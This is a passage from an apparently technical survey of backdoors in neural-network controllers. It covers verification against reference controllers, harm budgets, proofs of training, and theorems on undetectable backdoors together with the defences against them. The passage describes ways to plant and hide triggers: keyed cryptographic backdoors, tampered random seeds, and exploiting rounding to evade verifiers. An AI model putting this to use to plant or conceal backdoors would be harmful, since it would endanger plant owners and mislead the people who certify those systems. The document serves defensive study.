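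This covers every trigger in the domain without describing any of them. If the network has a second input z, such as the water temperature in the tank, the inequality must also hold for every z.

### Why anyone would imitate a controller they already have

The usual reason for using a network instead of the reference controller is speed. The reference is often a model predictive controller (MPC). At every step, it uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of future actions, finds the sequence of actions that minimises a cost function within the limits, applies the first action and starts again from the new state. An engineer can read its model, cost function and limits, which makes it easier to trust than a network. But it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, while a network only evaluates a formula.

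For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, engineers can compute the solution for all states in advance and store it as a list of linear pieces. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) points out that the number of pieces grows very quickly with the size of the state and the number of constraints, so the list may not fit into the memory of an embedded processor. Some power electronics also need a new action every few microseconds.

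In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained networks to imitate MPCs for two simulated plants, a chemical reactor and a drone that moves only up and down.

| | Reactor | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Network | 3 hidden layers of 32 | 3 hidden layers of 16 |
| Permitted error ε | 10% of the action range | 5% of the action range |
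| States at which they compared network and MPC | 6.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Largest error in 100 simulated runs | 2% of ε | 45% of ε |
| Time between decisions | 30 s | 50 ms |
| MPC computing time, mean and longest | 21 and 86 ms | 42 and 214 ms |
| Network computing time, mean and longest | 0.6 and 1.9 ms | 0.5 and 2.0 ms |

On a laptop, the drone's MPC sometimes took four times as long as the interval between decisions, so the drone needs the network. The reactor's MPC finishes in a tenth of a second, with half a minute left before the next decision, so an owner worried about backdoors could run it instead of the network, unless the plant's processor is far slower than the laptop.

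### Proving that the two stay close

Schwan and colleagues turn the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Take a neuron v = max(0, z) whose input z lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0. These constraints describe it exactly:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uβ, v ≤ z − ℓ(1 − β), with β equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force v = z if β = 1 and v = 0 if β = 0. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, similar constraints describe the MPC. A solver then searches for the state at which the two actions differ most. This involves no over-approximation, but every neuron that can switch doubles the number of possible combinations. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) studies how to keep ℓ and u close together so that solvers can handle larger networks. Rounding remains a concern,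 since Zombori and colleagues hid their backdoor from a verifier that also used a general-purpose solver.

Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, certified a small network this way. The plant is an object with a position and a velocity, and the action, between −1 and 1, accelerates it. The network has three hidden layers of eight neurons. They proved that its action is within 0.0009 of the MPC's across 74 per cent of the area in which the MPC has a solution. Nearly all of that error arises because they deliberately trained the network on a version of the MPC that stops just short of the limits. The network follows that version to within 0.000014.

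Alsmeier and colleagues use a different argument, which also works for nonlinear plants. Suppose the network matches the reference to within ε₀ at a set of sampled states, and every state in the domain is within δ of a suitable sample. Let L_ref and L be Lipschitz bounds for the two controllers. Then the error at any state is at most

ε₀ + (L_ref + L)δ.

For the reactor, this is 0.01 + (3.15 + 3.5) · 0.006 = 0.05. The argument does not depend on who trained the network, so a buyer with the reference controller could repeat the comparison on a finished network and compute L from its weights.

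L_ref is less certain, because Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from the slope of the MPC at 10,000 states. If the MPC is steeper somewhere else, the error there could exceed 0.05. This weakens the stability guarantee more than the protection against backdoors. A trigger still cannot produce a wild action in the sampled region, because L is a true upper bound and keeps the network's action at any state there within about 0.03 of the MPC's action at some state no more than 0.006 away.

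Halving δ in four dimensions requires 16 times as many samples. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) tests randomly chosen starting states instead of covering the whole domain, and derives a lower bound on the probability that the error stays within its limit. This suits unintentional errors, but if one starting state in a million leads to a trigger, a test of 10,000 random starts has a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

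### What a backdoor can do with a small error at every step

Suppose the tank's reference is u = −0.5x and a hidden behaviour may add an error of up to ε to every action. Near the mark, the error can move the level by at most 2ε, just as a small permitted influence of the temperature would. If the reference is the gentler u = −0.05x, the same error can move the level by 20ε, because the reference corrects so little of the deviation at each step. A bound of ε on the error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the reference corrects deviations.

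The attacker can also waste pumping. If the hidden behaviour alternates the sign of the error, the pump can keep moving the level back and forth forever in calm conditions. The maximum average movement is 4ε/3 per step.

The same calculation works for the published examples, since an MPC of this kind becomes a simple linear controller near its set point. In Li and You's plant, a constant error of 0.000014 would leave the object about 0.00002 from its set point, in a domain that extends to about ten. The drone's permitted error is 3 newtons of thrust, which would hold it roughly half a metre too high. These are small harms, and the specification limits them whatever the trigger is. But because the drone's ε is large, its MPC has to plan for large errors, so by the end of its prediction it must keep to an altitude range 31 per cent narrower and a speed range 37 per cent narrower.

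Small errors can still add a lot to the cost relative to the best possible cost. Li and You also trained a larger network, with 77,187 parameters, for a chain of masses with 12 state variables, but did not certify it. Two versions came to rest slightly less than 0.001 from the set point. When they started at a distance of 0.001, their costs over 1,000 steps were about 340 and 560 times the MPC's, because the MPC settles and then adds no further cost, while the network keeps adding a tiny amount indefinitely. When they started far from the set point, the extra cost was about 0.01 per cent. Nobody planted this error, but a backdoor could produce the same one.

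Li and You's remedy is to let the permitted error shrink as the plant approaches the set point, down to a small floor. In the tank, one could require |π(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1|x|, with no floor. The pump then removes 40 to 60 per cent of any deviation near the mark. In calm conditions it never overshoots there, so a backdoor can't waste any pumping.

### Where a reference does not help

A network that faithfully follows a bad reference controller is also bad. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) discusses a well-known example. Adding a safety filter to a controller that would otherwise reach its set point can create new resting points, where the plant may settle and stay. The plant can also drift away without limit while remaining "safe". Trusting the reference because it has a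 safety proof therefore repeats the mistake of trusting the network because it has one.

The reference must also specify a single action in each state. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side at equal cost, the MPC's action jumps from left to right at some line. A continuous network can't reproduce that jump, so near the line its error will exceed any small ε, whether or not it was trained honestly. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the optimiser chooses consistently when there are multiple solutions, and they exclude the states where the MPC's action is irregular.

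And often there is no reference, which is why the engineers trained a network in the first place.

### Bounding what the controller may cost

An owner without a reference controller can bound the harm directly. For the tank, the owner could require that the level settle within 0.2 metres of the mark (x² ≤ 0.04) from every starting level and under every permitted demand. This excludes the backdoor that moves the set point. It also excludes the one that fills the tank when the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres, because from 0.505 metres in calm conditions that controller raises the level to 1.005 metres, lowers it to 0.505 and repeats this forever.

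It does not exclude a switch to u = −1.5x, which meets the same bound with up to three times the pumping. Pumping therefore has to be in the bound too. A limit on each action would be too crude, since a pump that may use 0.1 metres per step can do so for ever with no demand to correct. It is better to give the pump a budget that depends on the work there is to do:

|u(0)| + … + |u(T)| ≤ |x(0)| + |w(0)| + … + |w(T)| for every T.

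A verifier can check this one step at a time. It is enough that

|x + π(x, z)| + |π(x, z)| ≤ |x| for every x and every z.

Adding w can increase the deviation by at most |w|, so summing the inequality over all steps gives the budget. The honest controller passes because it moves the level towards the mark and never past it, so each centimetre of pumping removes a centimetre of deviation. With u = −1.5x, the left-hand side is 2|x|, so the check fails. The same method works for other plants and costs, using a function V that falls at each step by at least that step's cost, less an allowance for the disturbance. This is a Lyapunov condition that includes the cost.

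| Hidden behaviour in the tank | Level bound | Pumping budget |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the set point to 1.7 m | excludes it | excludes it |
| Adds water at levels of 0.50 to 0.51 m | excludes it | excludes it |
| Switches to u = −1.5x | permits it | excludes it |
| Switches to u = −x | permits it | permits it |

The last behaviour passes both checks but is not harmless. When demand varies independently from step to step, u = −x works the pump about 73 per cent harder than the honest controller does, measured by root mean square. The budget doesn't catch this because it must cover the honest controller's worst case, in which demand pushes the same way at every step. The honest controller normally stays well below the budget, and a backdoor can use up the difference.

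A bound on long-run average cost also permits brief harms, because a harm that lasts ten minutes hardly changes a yearly average. The budget above avoids this by applying from every starting state and for every T.

### Can a list of harms be complete?

Suppose the owner cares about harms h₁ to hₘ and can tolerate at most cᵢ of each. Let Hᵢ(φ) be the worst permitted harm of kind i. If φ judges each action by itself, as a safe action set does, then

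φ excludes every harmful backdoor exactly when Hᵢ(φ) ≤ cᵢ for every i.

The reason is the same as for a single harm: no controller with a proof of φ can exceed Hᵢ(φ), and an attacker can put the most harmful permitted controller behind a trigger. (A relational property may reject that combination.)

Listing every harm is hard, even though a controller can affect the plant only through its actuators, which in the tank means one number per step. The harm that a sequence of these numbers does depends on things the model leaves out. For example, the same pumping costs more when electricity is expensive, and anyone who watches the tank's level may learn a secret from it. No verifier can find a harm missing from the list, because a proof about the model does not cover quantities that the model does not contain.

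Closeness to a reference partly avoids the problem, because it limits harms that nobody has listed. Suppose a harm rises by at most K per metre of level and at most K′ per metre of pump action. With an error of ε at each step, the level and the action can each differ by at most 2ε from what they would have been near the mark, so the extra harm per step is at most 2ε(K + K′), even if the owner doesn't know what the harm is.

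When heaters in different homes share a trigger, a proof for a single room still allows total demand to almost triple at once. If each heater has to stay within 0.05 degrees per step of a reference controller that normally adds one degree, the trigger can raise total demand by at most 5 per cent in that step, even though the specification still doesn't mention the grid.

This does not work for harms that jump at a threshold, where K is infinite, or for leaked secrets. A controller can transmit one bit per step by making its action slightly too large or too small, and someone who can see both the level and the pump can read the message however small ε is. Ruling out such leaks would require noninterference.

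### Proving how the network was trained

One could also ask for evidence about the training instead of the behaviour. A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that

θ = Train(D, r),

where θ stands for the finished weights, D for the data and r for the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples. The developer first publishes commitments to θ and D, which are short codes that fix their contents without revealing them. In a zero-knowledge version, the proof convinces a buyer that the stated procedure led from one to the other, and the developer's data stay secret.

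*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proving honest training as much harder than proving that a network computed a particular output, because training is long, random and orders of magnitude more complex. It credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea and measuring which parts of training account for most of the computation in a proof. A later system, Kaizen, makes it easier to combine the proofs of many small training steps into one. Work in 2026 has moved on to particular kinds of model, with *ZKBoost* (2026) covering XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covering large language models. The subtitle of *Training Witnesses* (2026), "Trusting the Training without Trusting the Trainer", describes what the buyer of a controller would want.

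The same assurance is simpler to get for small controllers. Alsmeier and colleagues trained theirs on a laptop, so a buyer with the data could repeat the training and compare the weights. Both sides would need to use the same random numbers and add in the same order, because rounding depends on that order. A cryptographic proof is useful when the data are secret or the training is too expensive to repeat.

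Either method rules out some ways to insert a backdoor. If the buyer installs the network that the proof is about, nobody can have altered its weights after training or swapped it for another network. The proof does not cover a module added next to the network.

The proof also doesn't show whether D was clean. For Wang and colleagues' ring-road controller, it would have correctly confirmed that the backdoored network came from the poisoned data. Rathbun and colleagues' malicious simulator is worse for the buyer, because the victim trains the controller personally and in good faith. Tampering with the random numbers can also be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the data are clean.

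Inspecting the data can help. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the data and weights. An auditor of the ring-road data could search for pairs of almost identical traffic situations with very different accelerations. But the auditor has to think of each check, and an attacker who knows the usual checks can prepare data that pass them.

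A proof of honest training is most useful to an owner who made the data or wrote the simulator and needs to rule out only a dishonest trainer. If the data came from an MPC, the owner can check directly how close the controller is to the MPC and doesn't need the proof. If the data came from the owner's simulator, there may be no reference to compare the controller with, so the proof provides assurance that the other checks don't. The proof would then have to cover every simulator step as well as the updates to the network.

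### Controllers that a program can check cell by cell

Much of the difficulty so far comes from the network, whose behaviour between two tested inputs is hard to bound. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that avoid this problem by dividing the input space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and taking a single action throughout each cell. Training still uses gradients, as for an ordinary network, but produces a circuit of small lookup tables. Evaluating the controller once in a cell shows what it does everywhere in that cell.

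Closed-loop verification becomes easier too. The verifier moves a box of states one step forward with the cell's exact action, splits the result along the cell boundaries and repeats. Only the plant needs an over-approximation. The circuit also computes with whole numbers, so the controller has no floating-point rounding for an attack to exploit.

Kresse and colleagues tried this on the spacecraft docking plant from the ARCH competition, whose prescribed network no tool has fully verified. They certified three of their own controllers from a larger initial set and through to docking, which took more than 850 steps, while the competition requires only 40. Each certificate took between 15 and 66 minutes, including repairs, and the controllers earned almost the same reward as the competition's network. They chose controllers that are easy to verify, so the result doesn't show that the original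 network can be verified. But their certificates also cover the last part of the approach, which would otherwise be left unchecked and could hide a trigger.

Kresse and colleagues mainly study repair. When verification fails, their program works backwards to find cells whose action must change, and adds a small table of corrections to the circuit. On a simulated car, the original controller caused no accident in 1,000 random runs, but verification found a possible collision at the third step. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, including some that the random runs had almost never visited. The paper leaves open whether those cells were dangerous or only appeared so because the verifier overestimates. In either case, the same kind of repair would overwrite a backdoor that causes crashes from a rarely visited state, without anyone recognising it as a backdoor.

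The repair corrects only the cells that prevent the safety proof and leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else. Any backdoor outside those cells therefore remains, and the controller can still take harmful actions inside the envelope.

For those, the owner can use the cells differently. Suppose the tank's controller distinguishes 400 levels, one centimetre apart, and 100 temperatures. A table of 40,000 actions then describes its whole behaviour. A program can compare each row across all the temperatures and find any influence of temperature exactly, without having to tighten bounds. If the table were printed as a picture, the backdoor that moves the set point would appear as a single odd stripe. The program can also easily compare the table with the reference u = −0.5x, although even the best action for a cell differs from the reference by up to 2.5 millimetres at the cell's edges.

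The number of cells grows quickly. In one docking controller the program corrected 3,309 cells, which Kresse and colleagues put at less than 0.001 per cent of the total, so there must have been more than 330 million. A computer that checks a million cells per second can check 330 million in under six minutes, but no person could look at them all. Six inputs divided as finely as the tank's temperature would give a trillion cells, and a controller that remembers past measurements needs more cells for its memory. The program also needs a criterion for each cell, and a safety specification for the docking craft allows many different thrusts in most of them.

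## Is a guarantee against backdoors achievable in principle?

A computer of unlimited speed could check every cell of any controller, but someone would still have to specify what each cell should contain. The missing specification is therefore a separate obstacle from limited computing power. Cryptography adds a third, because an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that no feasible examination of the weights reveals it. These obstacles don't justify the common claim that nobody can ever guarantee the absence of a backdoor, because the theorems behind that claim hold under particular conditions, and small controllers meet few of them.

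Without a specification, no amount of computation can determine whether a network has a backdoor, because the same weights can implement a feature or a backdoor depending on what the owner asked for. A program can only decide whether the network has a stated property, such as ignoring the temperature or staying close to a reference controller.

### Checking a single pass through the network

For ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, ·), a program can always settle such a question if linear inequalities express the property. Each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the output is a linear function of the input, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern violates the property. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the search always finishes. The same method can compare two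 copies of the network, with twice as many neurons, so a program can decide whether the temperature ever affects the pump.

The search may take far too long, though. The cruise controller in the ARCH competition has 100 neurons, which allows up to 10³⁰ patterns. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete. A program can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

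Verifiers can handle that cruise controller in seconds because they rule out many patterns at once. But an attacker who chooses the weights can aim for the verifier's worst case. The owner can respond by rejecting any network on which the verifier does not finish. Suppliers then have to train controllers that are easy to verify, as the designers of one of the ARCH robot controllers did, and some honest suppliers will fail to do this.

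### Loops that run without a time limit

A closed loop is harder to verify because the network's output affects its next input. Researchers already knew that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller. Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the problem remains undecidable even when the plant only stores the controller's output as the next state.

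The proof shows that the loop can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict whether a given list will ever reach its last line. A network with three inputs (the line number and the two counters) and six hidden layers can carry out one instruction each time the loop runs it. If the states with the last line number are defined as unsafe, a verifier that always answered correctly would predict whether any list reaches its last line, which is impossible.

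Simpler controllers do not avoid the difficulty. Schilling and Zimmermann show that one hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs, and they mention an earlier proof of the same kind for decision-tree controllers. Keeping the numbers small does not help either, because a number between 0 and 1 can store a long calculation in its digits. A 1991 result by Siegelmann and Sontag covers networks whose neurons never output more than 1. A real processor keeps a limited number of digits, so it has a finite number of states, but three 32-bit numbers alone have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations.

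A partial solution exists for plants described by multi-mode linear maps, which follow one of several linear formulas depending on which region contains the current state and action. Such maps can describe adaptive cruise control, for example. A program can compute exactly which states the loop can enter after one step, two steps and so on, and compare each set with the unsafe states. If the loop can become unsafe, the program eventually detects this, but otherwise it runs forever, so Schilling and Zimmermann call the problem semi-decidable. The program always finishes when it checks only a fixed number of steps, so the theorem does not rule out proofs like those in the ARCH competition.

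The theorem also does not prevent an invariance proof, which examines only one step. For the tank, this proof is a finite check of the network. The theorem only implies that no program can find a suitable invariant set for every safe loop. An owner can ask the supplier to provide the set and then check it. Checking a memoryless controller's response to an irrelevant input, or its distance from a reference, does not require the closed loop.

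### What the theorems on hidden backdoors state

Cryptographers have studied the separate question of whether an examiner can tell a backdoored network from an honest one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for classifiers with two possible answers. The attacker replaces an honest training algorithm, Train, with an algorithm called Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the other answer.

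The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs of Backdoor and Train apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

In the black-box version, the examiner can only run the classifier on chosen inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient examiner can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

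In the white-box version, the examiner also has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used. The theorems for this version cover two kinds of classifier built from a single layer of random features, one using Random Fourier Features and the other using a hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for the Fourier method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the ReLU networks assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random graph. A buyer can block these attacks by supplying the random numbers, and a proof of training would have to cover those numbers.

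Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, with m smaller than n.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they turn small differences into small ones and large differences into large ones.
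- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Their backdoor does the opposite of the earlier one. The attacker knows a secret vector z, and adding z to any input x barely changes the output. An attacker could use this to hide a real change in the plant from a controller.

The theorem has two parts. First, for any test that examines the complete network, the probability of a positive result differs between backdoored and honest networks by at most about √(m/n). This holds even if the test has unlimited time, and it relies on no unproved assumption. Second, someone without z cannot efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The attacker's pairs are closer by a factor of at least about

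2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the remaining layers distort distances. This part assumes that lattice problems are hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 backdoor for Random Fourier Features, though hidden, gives the attacker no advantage. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the attacker can with it.

### A controller with a dozen inputs

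These theorems describe what happens as networks grow, so they guarantee little about a small one.

| Theorem | Networks covered | Examiner who cannot detect the backdoor | With twelve measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, black-box | any classifier | efficient, can only run the network | possible, but a verifier also reads the weights |
| 2022, white-box | one layer of random features | efficient, has weights, data and random numbers | the underlying puzzles are easy |
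| 2026 | deep, with a fixed random first layer | has the complete network and unlimited time | the bound is too weak to hide anything |

The black-box result is the most relevant to small controllers. Twelve 32-bit measurements contain 384 bits, which leaves room for a 128-bit password in their last digits. Nobody would find it by running the network, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible passwords. But a verifier can use the weights to bound the action over a whole range of measurements, as the tank's safety proof did for the temperature. A network that checks digital signatures would also need far more neurons than the ARCH controllers have, so an owner could reasonably question its size.

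The white-box theorems of 2022 depend on certain puzzles being hard to solve. These puzzles have about as many dimensions as the network has inputs, and a laptop can solve twelve-dimensional ones by trying the possibilities.

For the 2026 theorem, take n = 12. The remaining layers cannot preserve distances if they turn many numbers into few, so m can be no larger than the number of actions, say three. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, √(m/n) is then 0.5, which would let a test do far better than guessing. The attacker's advantage is at most 2.7 by the same rough calculation. The secret vector has twelve entries, each 1 or −1, so an examiner can try all 4,096 possibilities.

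To bring √(m/n) down to 0.01 with m = 3, the controller would need about 30,000 inputs, roughly the number of pixels in a small camera image. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a controller that reads a camera could meet that condition too. But its designers would still have to reduce each image to three random sums before the trained part of the network processed it, and such a controller would drive a car poorly.

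Other constructions cover more networks. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient method can tell apart two with the same behaviour. It is still far from practical, and even the honest networks in that theorem must contain scrambled circuits. Two constructions from 2026 target more ordinary image classifiers. None of these results shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a small controller from someone who analyses it exhaustively.

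### Why a proof for every input still holds

Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but no efficient algorithm could distinguish this classifier from a robust one.

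A sound verifier cannot prove that a backdoored classifier is robust, because the classifier is not robust. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier proves robustness for an honestly trained network with probability p. For a backdoored network, that probability is zero, so the verifier distinguishes the two kinds of network with advantage p. If the backdoor is undetectable, p must be close to zero.

The theorem thus predicts that efficient verifiers will almost always fail on the honest networks as well, but a completed proof is still valid. Conversely, if an efficient verifier regularly proves a property for the networks that a training method produces, then no backdoor that violates this property can be undetectable for that method. Athavale and colleagues proved that gender could not change a credit rating given with more than 50 per cent confidence, which ruled out every such trigger in that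 input, regardless of how the network was trained.

To rule out a backdoor, a proof must establish a property that the backdoor would violate. For the backdoor that shifts the tank's set point, that property must be a relational requirement or closeness to a reference, since safety alone is not enough. The proof must also cover every value that can reach the network's inputs, down to the last digit, because a cryptographic trigger may change a measurement by less than its normal noise. Finally, it must cover the arithmetic of the deployed program and any module added next to the network.

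The 2026 backdoor shows that requiring such a proof may mean rejecting honest networks along with backdoored ones. Every network that meets the three conditions, even an honestly trained one, has pairs of distant inputs with almost the same output. If a reference controller would act very differently on two such inputs, x and x + z, a backdoored network would fail a proof of closeness, and an honest one could fail for the same reason. The owner would then have to reject both, even though nobody knows how to find such pairs in the honest network.

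### Judging one input at a time

The owner could instead wait for a suspicious input and examine it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines when this is possible, using a game in which the players know a class F of possible functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of normal inputs and an original function f from F.
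2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f at x\*, but on inputs from D it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

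The trigger x\* is drawn after the attacker chooses f, which prevents the attacker from choosing f to suit the trigger. Suppose that every function in F answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could start with the function that answers yes at x\* and plant the backdoor by moving the yes to another input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that answers no on the given input and yes on some other one, and could only guess.

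Without limits on computation, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in F can assign yes and no in every combination. For a heater that switches on below some temperature it is 1, since no setting of the threshold turns the heater off in a cold room and on in a warmer one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

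max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender uses the function's answers on a few random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious one, repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

Very rare triggers are easier to catch because they leave nearly all the network's other answers unchanged. Networks with thousands of weights typically have a VC dimension in the thousands or more, so ε, the probability that a random input activates the trigger, has to be far below one in a thousand for the defence to work reliably.

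A defender with limited computing time does less well. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the class also has an efficient defence. The reverse is false, so defending can be easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, a defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so an efficient defence for networks has to rely on some restriction on their form.

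Most backdoors in controllers fall outside this game because the attacker chooses the trigger, such as the robot's charging station or the tank's rare temperature, rather than having it drawn at random. The game fits an attacker who has to act in whatever situation arises, for example by making a vehicle fail at a time someone else sets. Even then, flagging the input helps only if a backup controller can take over.

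### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take the idea from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, a user can draw a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels u. Each input looks random, so it is rarely a faulty one, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

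The same trick works on the tank controller that adds water when the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres. Within a metre of the mark, the correct action is −0.5x. At a level of 0.505 metres, the owner can draw r at random between −1 and 0.495 and use

π(0.505 + r) − π(r)

in place of π(0.505). If both values of π are correct, the result is −0.2525, the right action. Only about one draw in 150 lands in the faulty band, so the median of several draws removes the backdoor without anyone having located it.

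The calculation relies on the correct controller being linear in that range. Each of Goldwasser and colleagues' methods relies on a similar property. One method produces a complete clean model if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. This class of yes-or-no functions includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. Other methods correct one answer at a time if the correct function is close to linear or to a polynomial. The methods only need to run the supplied network, which may contain any backdoor as long as the network is accurate on average. A method succeeds if the corrected answers are essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor.

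Here the attacker may choose the input to be corrected, which suits a controller better than the random trigger in the defendability game. The difficulty is the form of the correct function. Engineers rarely need a network when the best controller is linear, and for nonlinear plants they may know almost nothing about the best controller's form. The wrapped controller also behaves differently from the one the verifier checked, so its owner would need a new safety proof.

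Adding small random changes to the input and averaging the results needs no such formula. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues found that this defence requires a known limit on how far a trigger can move the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the owner will add can use a larger change. A related objection in the 2024 paper is that an attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a given one. If the tank's faulty band were 20 centimetres wide, averaging over one centimetre on either side of its centre would change nothing, but the random values of r would still miss the band most of the time.

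### Filtering the measurements

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defends controllers trained by reinforcement learning by filtering their observations. The user has downloaded a controller and lacks the resources to train another, but can run it for a while with no attacker present. The observations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The user finds the d directions with the largest variance, which span the "safe subspace" E, and from then on removes every component outside E from each observation before passing it to the network.

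In the tank with two level gauges, one backdoor adds water when the readings differ by more than 0.2 metres. In clean operation the gauges nearly agree, so almost all the variation is in their average. Filtering replaces both readings with that average, which removes the difference, so the backdoor can never activate. The controller without the backdoor uses the average anyway, so filtering doesn't make it worse. The filter is a linear layer in front of the network, so a verifier can include it in the analysis. A proof for every possible average then covers every pair of readings, provided it allows for the error in the average.

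Bharti and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for observations with D components. Let V\* be the best total reward in the clean environment, with rewards between 0 and 1 and later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Let V be the reward of the filtered controller under attack. With high probability,

V\* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

The numbers λ are the variances in the removed directions, and L limits how fast the controller's action probabilities change with its input. The first term is the loss from discarding real information. The second term, ε, comes from estimating E from a limited number of clean observations. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε².

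The trigger does not appear in the bound because the proof assumes that it lies entirely in the directions that filtering removes. The proof also assumes that the controller is optimal without the trigger, that L is finite, and that triggered observations have a bounded average size.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100, while 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L times the square root is 0.01, the bound permits a loss of 100, which is the entire reward, so it guarantees nothing. The filter worked well in experiments on two Atari games, but the triggers were a memory byte that the game never uses and a white square in a corner of the screen.

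Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried a less conspicuous trigger in one of those games, Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger was a missing tile, in an arrangement that looks ordinary but is practically impossible under the game's rules. The filter removed the white square but left the missing tile visible. Using more clean observations or changing the number of directions did not restore the controller's performance, though it improved slightly when the filter kept over 25,000 directions. Running the method also took several days, longer than training the controller had.

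Vyas and colleagues then looked for triggers in the activity of the network's neurons. In a grid world where an agent has to avoid lava, the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. Detectors trained only on clean episodes caught up to 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. This is evidence that ordinary-looking triggers can leave unusual traces inside a network. But the detectors don't guarantee that a network has no backdoor, and an attacker who expects them could try to train the network to leave fainter traces.

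*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to mobile networks, whose operators increasingly buy trained controllers from other companies. The controller's 160 inputs are 20 successive readings of eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength. In tests against four kinds of backdoor attack, the filter restored all the lost performance and blocked at least 99.5 per cent of the attacks, with as few as eight clean samples.

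In these main tests, however, the researchers had first removed the part of each trigger that lay in the safe subspace. The filter then deletes what remains almost by definition. To find out what happens otherwise, they measured the share of a trigger Δ that lies in the removed directions:

η = ‖removed part of Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

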